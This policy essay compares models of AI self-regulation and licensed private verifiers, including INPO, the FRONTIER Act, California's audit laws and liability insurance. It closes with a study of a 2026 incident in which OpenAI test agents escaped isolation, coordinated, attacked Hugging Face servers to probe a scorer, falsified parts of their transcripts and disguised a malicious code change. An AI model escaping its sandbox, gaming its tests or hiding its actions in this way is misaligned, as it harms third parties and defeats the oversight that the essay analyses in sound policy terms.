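The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies much less on legal powers of its own. American reactor operators founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors, who include staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but the operators' chief executives learn them at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the other chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and uses the grades in setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, inspects them separately and can shut them down.

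*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, shows both the strength and the limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its criticism had little force until the regulator acted. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the top executives soon left.

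American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. They produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, partly because they had far fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and larger companies with more experience took over many of the plants. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections had caught it.

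Critics of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) mostly object to its secrecy. Confidential grades encourage plant staff to be frank with inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has its own people on site, so the public doesn't depend on INPO's word. Without the NRC, residents near a plant couldn't tell whether the industry had covered up a bad grade.

Nuclear operators also had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's mistakes. In 1979, another serious accident anywhere might have closed all their plants. Most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing what they learned. AI developers face some of the same risk, since the break-ins of 2026 led to demands for regulation of the whole industry. But they compete for the same customers, and an embarrassment for OpenAI could increase Anthropic's sales. SAFA would have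 something like INPO's peer pressure, but so far it has no mutual insurer or licensing regulator to back it up.

### Months instead of years

The best argument for a self-regulator is that the people who understand the controls can update the rules quickly, though how quickly depends on who has to approve the changes. American securities law gives the SEC 45 days from publication to decide on an ordinary rule proposal from FINRA, and up to 240 days on a contested one. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would grow about 1.3-fold in 45 days and fourfold in 240, far less than in the two years a legislature might take.

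SAFA could adopt rules sooner because no supervisor would have to approve them, but companies don't always want to write rules, even when they can do so quickly. Thomas expects that a self-regulator left alone would write one set of rules that satisfied its legal duties and then stop. He proposes a supervisor that can request a rule on a specific subject by a legal deadline, and impose its own if the response is inadequate. Companies would generally rather write a rule themselves than accept one from officials, so the supervisor might rarely have to impose one.

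The supervisor has to be able to write a tolerable rule itself, because developers would have little to fear from a deadline if they knew that nobody at the agency could write a competent alternative. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for about ten. Thomas proposes turning CAISI's testing staff into a separate supervising agency, which Congress would have to build up.

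Thomas accepts that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same high salaries, industry funding and exemptions from slow procedures, but points out that it has never done so for a government agency and has done so repeatedly for self-regulators. This argument depends on what Congress will pass, so a country with a more flexible civil service might reasonably choose a government agency instead.

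### Capture

Private standards have long helped the companies that write them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit (the pipes that protect wiring) wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and to vote at its 1980 meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost 394 to 390. The steel companies said plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire, and may have believed it, but most of their recruits were there only to vote.

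Developers outside SAFA fear something similar. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. For example, a rule that every model sold must be hosted by its developer and monitored would reduce some real risks, but it would also destroy the business of companies whose customers run the models themselves.

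The two most detailed designs differ on the remedy. Thomas relies mainly on the board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three seats, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members. Industry members would represent all the developers, and no company would be guaranteed a seat. Only the board could remove its members.

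Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubt that a board's make-up can do this much. They mention "composition drift", in which public members' interests gradually move closer to the industry's. On a board like FINRA's, only two of the 12 public governors would have to side with a united industry group to give it a majority. Thomas's appointment rule could make such support more likely, because industry members could keep rejecting candidates until they got agreeable ones.

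Nguyen and colleagues would instead separate three jobs. People paid entirely with non-industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Developers would have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report. The body would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at one point in time.

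Their design deals better with the democratic deficit, since companies would not fund the work of defining acceptable safety. But a donor or a government would have to fund it every year, and the work would probably be slower, because writers outside the companies would have to learn about each new technique from the people who built it. Thomas wants a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would reduce any one developer's influence over the budget but not remove it, since Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models.

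A body built on either design would have to protect secrets that FINRA has never handled. With early access to every leading model, it would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing unclassified ratings, giving developers confidential findings and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities. They want those categories defined before the first test, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

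### Competition law

Safety rules can also become a cover for collusion. American competition law generally allows companies to agree on how to run a test or report an incident. Agreements between competitors to limit what they sell face much more scrutiny. An agreement to delay new models until everyone has better safeguards could be seen as such a limit, so some of the most valuable agreements between developers are also among the most legally risky.

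Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for a narrow waiver so that laboratories can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable, because the companies asking for the waiver are already ahead and would gain from a rule that slowed everyone equally.

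Thomas wants Congress to include an antitrust exception for safety coordination in the law that sets up the self-regulator. He suggests that, until then, the president sponsor an early version of the body under the Defense Production Act, which can shield voluntary agreements between companies from antitrust liability. This early body could draft testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could refuse to buy from companies that ignored them. Companies would have a public record of what the government had allowed them to discuss, which is safer for them and their customers than private talks. But the plan depends on the president's support, and this administration has already let one draft order stall.

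### Would it displace legislation?

A weak self-regulator may be worse than none if legislators treat it as a reason to do nothing. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws this lesson from finance, where it argues that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

The record of earlier promises supports him to some extent. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked the 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration whether they would keep them. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Declining to comment doesn't mean a company has abandoned its commitments, but companies may take such promises less seriously under a new president.

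Congress passed no frontier AI law in the nine weeks after the accord, but it had not passed one before either, so this is little evidence that the accord displaced legislation. At least one signatory does not treat the accord as a substitute for legislation. Amodei welcomed it but argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that legislation set federal minimum standards, let states exceed them, and keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed every rule.

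David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and startups can't (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A law can favour incumbents just as a private standard can. But legislators can exempt small companies after a public debate, whereas companies outside SAFA would depend on its members to exempt them.

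The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but gives no date. Congress could set a date for the four layers to become compulsory, and leave state laws in force until a supervised body had shown that it would punish a member.

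## Private verifiers licensed by government

Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which several private regulators compete, whereas the members of an industry standards body share and fund a single rule-maker. A government decides what outcome it wants and licenses companies or non-profits that can show they achieve it. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and can switch to another that is cheaper or more efficient. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

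Self-driving cars are probably the easiest example. A government might set a maximum accident rate and leave private regulators to work out how to meet it. One regulator might collect data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving. Officials would count the accidents among each regulator's clients and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients crashed too often.

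Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, which the licence is supposed to guarantee. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in better testing tools, which they doubt the public sector would build. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so governments could share its services without first agreeing on detailed rules.

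For frontier AI, they describe a market in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) to stop people using models to build biological weapons. The six governance tasks would divide roughly as follows.

| Task | Who does it | In the biological weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Government | Requires "high confidence" that attackers cannot get dangerous help from a model |
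| Writing technical standards | Private regulator | Chooses the tests and the pass mark |
| Building controls | Mostly the developer | Trains the model to refuse and filters its answers |
| Testing controls | Private regulator, with government checking its work | Tries to get past the filters |
| Compelling and punishing | Private regulator by contract, government through the licence | Fines the developer; the government can revoke a lax regulator's licence |
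| Revising all of these | Government for the outcome, private regulator for the methods | Officials raise the bar as they learn; the regulator updates its tests |

This division addresses both the technical and the democratic deficit, but it depends on officials being able to tell whether a private regulator has achieved the outcome. They can do this for some behaviour. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. Nobody has a comparable measure for the risk of a biological attack. In the red-teaming example, a government expert group would decide what "high confidence" means, and at first it would have little evidence beyond the applicants' own submissions.

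### Ball's voluntary version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which developers that meet a licensed private body's standards would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse their models. If a criminal used such a developer's model to rob people's bank accounts, the victims could still sue the criminal but generally not the developer. The private body would oversee the company as a whole rather than each model, because developers now update their models almost weekly.

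Private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Government would audit the bodies periodically and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose its protection. As a side benefit, Ball suggests, a private body could pass safety information between developers when competition law makes it risky for them to share it directly.

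How strict a private body can be depends on how much developers fear lawsuits. Suppose a developer sees a 1 per cent chance each year of a $2 billion judgment for misuse. Protection from that judgment is worth about $20 million a year, and a private body whose demands cost more than that will lose the developer as a customer. A start-up with little money to lose would value the protection less, however dangerous its model. Victims would also give up a possible source of compensation, so the public gains from the exchange only if the standards go well beyond what developers already do.

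### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would require private oversight of the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action by early September beyond referral to committee. The Commerce Department would license the private assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs).

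A frontier developer would have to hire an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need only a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, of whether they had followed their own safety framework. These thresholds would cover some well-funded start-ups that the state laws miss.

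Unlike the Illinois auditors, IVOs would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer had declined to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would cut the risk by 90 per cent. British workplace safety law is stricter on this point, because employers must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

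Congress would set the acceptable level of risk, but only in very general terms. An IVO would have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and the developer paying for the estimate would prefer the benefits to look large. The people who benefit may also not be the people at risk.

To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, the qualifications of its staff, how it would correct faults and how it would keep its methods up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Once hired, the IVO would have access that few assessors have now. It could see unredacted records, examine systems and interview staff, as far as it reasonably needed to, and it would also assess models that the developer used only internally.

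| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| IVO's regular report | At least every six months |
| Developer's written response to the IVO | 14 days after receiving the report |
| IVO's opinion on that response | 7 days later |
| Developer's publication of a summary and redacted report | 30 days after receiving the report |
| IVO's notice that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | 7 days after it reaches that conclusion |
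| IVO's referral of an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary | 72 hours after it reaches that conclusion |

The government and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer could not press for changes before the government saw it. The seven-day notice resembles Brundage and colleagues' proposal that findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, although an independent verification organization would still have to notice that an assumption no longer held. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and losing control of a model would count as one even if nobody was hurt.

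After a referral, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal requiring a new finding. Each order would have to explain the danger, which the June directive against Fable 5 reportedly did not do, and state what would end the suspension.

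The bill is weaker on ordinary faults. A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for denying an IVO access or failing to explain how it would respond to a recommendation. The verification section lists no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although the Under Secretary would make rules on when a correction is mandatory.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had misled the government in its plan, lost its independence, or relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if the models it had verified did not meet the standard, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This exception would give IVOs a strong reason to report faults, but it may also tempt them to list every conceivable fault, which would make the important ones harder to find.

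Almost nobody could sue an IVO for careless work. After a catastrophe, a plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small non-profit might turn down the work, because one judgment could bankrupt it. But the immunity also makes losing its licence the main penalty a careless IVO would face.

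IVOs would also start work fairly late. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. Even if the department issued that licence on the day the rules came out, developers would not have to hire an IVO until about 18 months after the bill became law. Time horizons could grow sixfold to 23-fold in that time.

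### What California signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on private auditors on 9 September. The FRONTIER Act could override parts of them. SB 813 started as a much bolder bill. In a January draft, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have certified AI models and ensured that developers took heightened care to prevent injury. In another draft, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, a state commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard".

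The final law omits the commission, the certificates and an earlier proposal to shield developers from tort claims. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria for designating expert auditors as IVOs. It must also set out how it will suspend them or end their designation. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

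SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not decisive. SB 813 therefore creates something closer to a professional qualification than a regulatory market. It could still help a court decide how much weight to give an audit, or help a developer in Illinois find a competent auditor.

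Connecticut enacted a pilot in the spring that lets it approve up to five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Certification there would help a company in court but not shield it completely. The pilot was arguably the first law of its kind, although Sen. McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls California's law a "first-in-the-nation framework".

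The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only auditors on a public register may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law on an AI system. An auditor may not check its own work or assign anyone who helped run the audited activity at the company in the previous 12 months. Its report must describe any material gaps in access. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

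Individual auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Legislators dropped a 12-month cooling-off period that was in an earlier draft. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. AB 1405 does not require any developer to have an audit either, so for frontier AI the two laws mostly prepare for a requirement that California has not yet imposed.

### Would competition improve verification?

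Supporters of IVOs expect good ones to win customers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that IVOs will also fear losing their licences. Fathom, the non-profit that turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, wants competing verifiers to be accountable for "real-world outcomes". (Ball was a fellow at both organisations when he published his paper.) But a strict verifier may well look slow and expensive to a developer, because it finds problems that need fixing.

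Suppose a developer's test environment has a flaw that could let agents escape. A strict verifier would require a repair that delays a model and costs $100 million, while a lenient one would accept a promise to look into it. If *q* is the chance that officials later find the flaw and *P* is the penalty, choosing the strict verifier makes financial sense for the developer only when *qP* exceeds $100 million.

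| Chance that officials find the flaw | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than $200 million |
| 10% | More than $1 billion |
| 1% | More than $10 billion |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine for a violation that continued for a year could reach $365 million, so the chance of detection would have to be above 27 per cent to deter the developer. This calculation overstates the bill's deterrent effect, because choosing the more lenient of two licensed IVOs would not be a violation. But developers have other reasons to prefer a strict verifier. If the developer expected the flaw to cost it $60 million in lost customers and lawsuits, the expected penalty would have to exceed only the remaining $40 million.

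Verifiers face a similar choice. Suppose a verifier has *n* equally profitable clients, and one of them threatens to leave unless it overlooks the flaw. If the verifier refuses, it keeps *n* − 1 clients. If it agrees, it keeps all *n* unless it loses its licence, which happens with probability *r*. Refusing is more profitable when

*n* − 1 > *n*(1 − *r*), or *r* > 1/*n*

A 10 per cent risk of losing its licence is about enough to keep a verifier with ten clients honest. If it has two clients, the risk has to exceed 50 per cent, and if it has only one, it has no financial reason to refuse.

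The FRONTIER Act would probably create a small market for IVOs. If five developers were large enough to need an IVO and three IVOs shared them, each would have one or two clients. Hadfield and Clark want each market to have enough customers to support several private regulators, and suggest that governments might limit any one regulator's share. With only five customers, however, each additional IVO would make the others more dependent on the clients they have. Income from outside the AI industry would reduce that dependence.

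Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence if that would leave too few verifiers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, leaving four large firms to audit most big American companies. In 2005, prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, for $456 million for selling illegal tax shelters, instead of taking it to trial. Many observers thought fear of losing another large auditor was part of the reason.

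Evidence from other industries is not encouraging. In parts of the United States, private garages test car emissions under government licence, and drivers choose and pay the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings became less informative as Fitch, the third large agency, gained market share. Neither study was an experiment, and garages with more competitors nearby may differ in other ways. But emissions tests have a clear numerical limit, so garages should have been easier to supervise than IVOs would be.

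Real-world outcomes will rarely expose a lenient verifier. If a verifier had three clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be an 86 per cent chance of no catastrophe in five years, and the verifier could then point to a perfect record. Officials would learn more from near misses, if developers had to report them.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Under the EU's system for medical devices, governments designate private "notified bodies" to assess manufacturers, and each manufacturer chooses and pays the body that assesses it. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

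TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2006 and announced every visit in advance. It did not inspect the company's business records or have the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud at the factory in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A court convicted PIP's founder in 2013.

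The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. Germany's highest civil court then rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but a French appeal court held in 2021 that the company had been negligent.

TÜV Rheinland says PIP deceived it, and nobody has shown that the certifier knew of the fraud. The case is therefore stronger evidence of weak checking than of a certifier going easy on a client. But competition for clients can also weaken checking, because a certifier that demands more than the rules require may lose the client to one that doesn't. AI developers may be harder to check than PIP was, because a laboratory could have identified the industrial silicone from a sample, while a gap in a developer's monitoring may not show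 up in any single test.

After the scandal, the EU required surprise audits at least once every five years, tests of product samples and closer supervision of notified bodies. Fewer bodies qualified under the new rules, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers more time, partly because of the backlog. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs much broader access than TÜV Rheinland used. It does not require surprise inspections, but the Under Secretary could add them to the minimum requirements for an assessment. If the Commerce Department set its licensing standards high, as it should, it could also face a shortage of qualified verifiers.

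### Putting an insurer's money at risk

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, objects that IVOs have the wrong incentives because developers would typically choose and pay them. The AI Frontiers essay, which the institute also published, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would assess the developer, set a premium and pay the claims if it had judged the risk badly. An IVO that made the same mistake under the FRONTIER Act would usually owe the victims nothing.

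Insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened. For a policy that paid out $10 billion, an insurer would have to charge about $10 million a year, before costs and profit, if the yearly chance of a claim was one in 1,000, and $100 million if it was one in 100. Even if ten developers went ten years without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly risk of nearly 3 per cent for each developer.

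The largest losses would also exceed the limit of any insurance policy. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion and the insurer owed $10 billion, the insurer would bear 1 per cent of the loss and base its premium on that share. American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, but these arrangements cover at most roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any losses above that.

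Insurers compete for customers too, and one that underestimates a rare risk can look successful for years. AIG earned steady fees from guaranteeing mortgage securities until 2008, when the government had to rescue it. Lawmakers would need to set minimum reserves for AI insurers, which would require someone to estimate the risk.

Insurance seems better suited to break-ins like those at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. The losses are smaller, and there may be enough incidents for insurers to learn which precautions work. But insurance depends on people being able to sue the developer. If Ball's scheme protected developers from claims over misuse, insurers would have little reason to care about it. A law could require insurance for these smaller harms and leave catastrophic risk to IVOs under close public supervision.

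### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues suggest a public "auditor of auditors" to provide that supervision. Financial auditors in the United States have had one since Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Its inspectors re-examine some of each firm's audits, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. In 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board seeks out riskier audits to inspect, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, the figure is high for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of inspections.

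The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary many of the powers an auditor of auditors needs, including access to IVOs' unredacted reports and supporting evidence. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to see whether it reproduced an earlier finding. Suppose officials rechecked one report in five at random, and each recheck of a lenient report had a four-in-five chance of exposing the leniency. An IVO that wrote two lenient reports a year for one client would have a 29 per cent chance of exposure in the first year and 50 per cent over two years. Those odds would be about enough to deter an IVO with two clients, provided that it would lose its licence if exposed.

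Five developers would produce at least ten regular reports a year, so officials would have to recheck only two. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, which suggests two rechecks would cost at least a fifth of CAISI's current budget. The government could afford that, but it would need engineers who could recognise a lenient report, and it has had trouble hiring and keeping them.

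The Under Secretary could further reduce the pressure on IVOs by assigning each developer an IVO, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors to factories, or by requiring developers to get approval before switching. Developers would lose some of their freedom to choose among IVOs, which Hadfield and Clark consider essential to competition, but competition would be limited anyway in a market with five customers.

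## One incident and the speed of each response

No licensed verifier has yet had to deal with a serious AI incident. But the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the arrangements that already existed, and the public record of who did what and when is now fairly full.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and the agents should have had no route to the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6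 Sol. OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents already had answers that would have passed.

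### The timetable

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack ended on 13 July |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and starts containing them | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 8 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 12 |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees the scope of an outside investigation | 16 |
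| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | 36 |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their reports | 44 |
| By 6 September | The press reports an investigation by California's attorney general | 55 |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | At most 60 |
| 30 September | An FTC official confirms an inquiry into several developers | 79 |
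| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 126 |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios reported Hawley's inquiry in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Reuters reported the FTC official's confirmation of the agency's inquiry, but that inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. The 79 days therefore show when the public heard of the inquiry, not how fast the FTC reacted.

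Counting from 13 July also makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because the company had several earlier chances to act, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert, or about 55 days from the late May discovery, to recognise what it was dealing with.

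The state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", quoted in the Los Angeles Times, is therefore more convincing as of July than as of May. OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. By 5 July its staff had seen evidence of most of these, although the leaders of its incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages.

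Chance also helped OpenAI identify its agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any OpenAI data. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off an alert. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. OpenAI's account gives its staff a little more credit than California's complaint does, but they still needed Hugging Face's help to make the connection.

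### What OpenAI learned and changed

Only OpenAI could trace the behaviour back through training. It found cases in which a model had earned a reward for copying a hidden answer or tampering with its environment, which encouraged it to do so again. In one training run behind the main model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication by agents in that run did not become much more common, but what they shared became more serious. This is probably the most useful finding for other developers, because they train their models in similar ways.

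OpenAI has since restricted network access across its research systems and put high-risk agents behind two independent layers of isolation. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had concentrated on internal coding, now also covers training and evaluation. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, staff should have paused the run on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe enough.

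These changes came much faster than any law could have required, but they don't bind other developers, and OpenAI can relax them. OpenAI also could not give the public an independent account of its own conduct. In its first statement, on 21 July, it said the models were "hyperfocused" on getting test solutions (OpenAI, 2026), and it gave much the same explanation in its technical report five weeks later. METR had many of the same records but reached a different conclusion about the models' main motive.

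### Six days on site

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. At first they had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and later about 285. They warned OpenAI that this might not be enough to support firm conclusions. After the second visit, OpenAI checked and found that the set contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

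For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always on a small scale. If they had published the draft they finished on 1 August, their report would have come out 25 days sooner but without this finding.

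The investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Even if each had only a million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors and expect they missed others.

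GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, it did not make clear that one agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test. They saw no sign that it was lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Another developer's model would have been a better choice, or at least a useful check, but OpenAI might not have wanted to send unreleased transcripts to a competitor.

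The investigators answered seven questions agreed with OpenAI. These covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid anything. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

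METR also disclosed that it worried a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is a good argument for giving investigators a legal right of access after a serious incident, because they would then have less reason to worry about whether companies will invite them.

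### What the authorities could and couldn't do

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, so the authorities heard about it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint once OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent matters for a criminal case, but much less for deciding whether OpenAI had tested its models carelessly.

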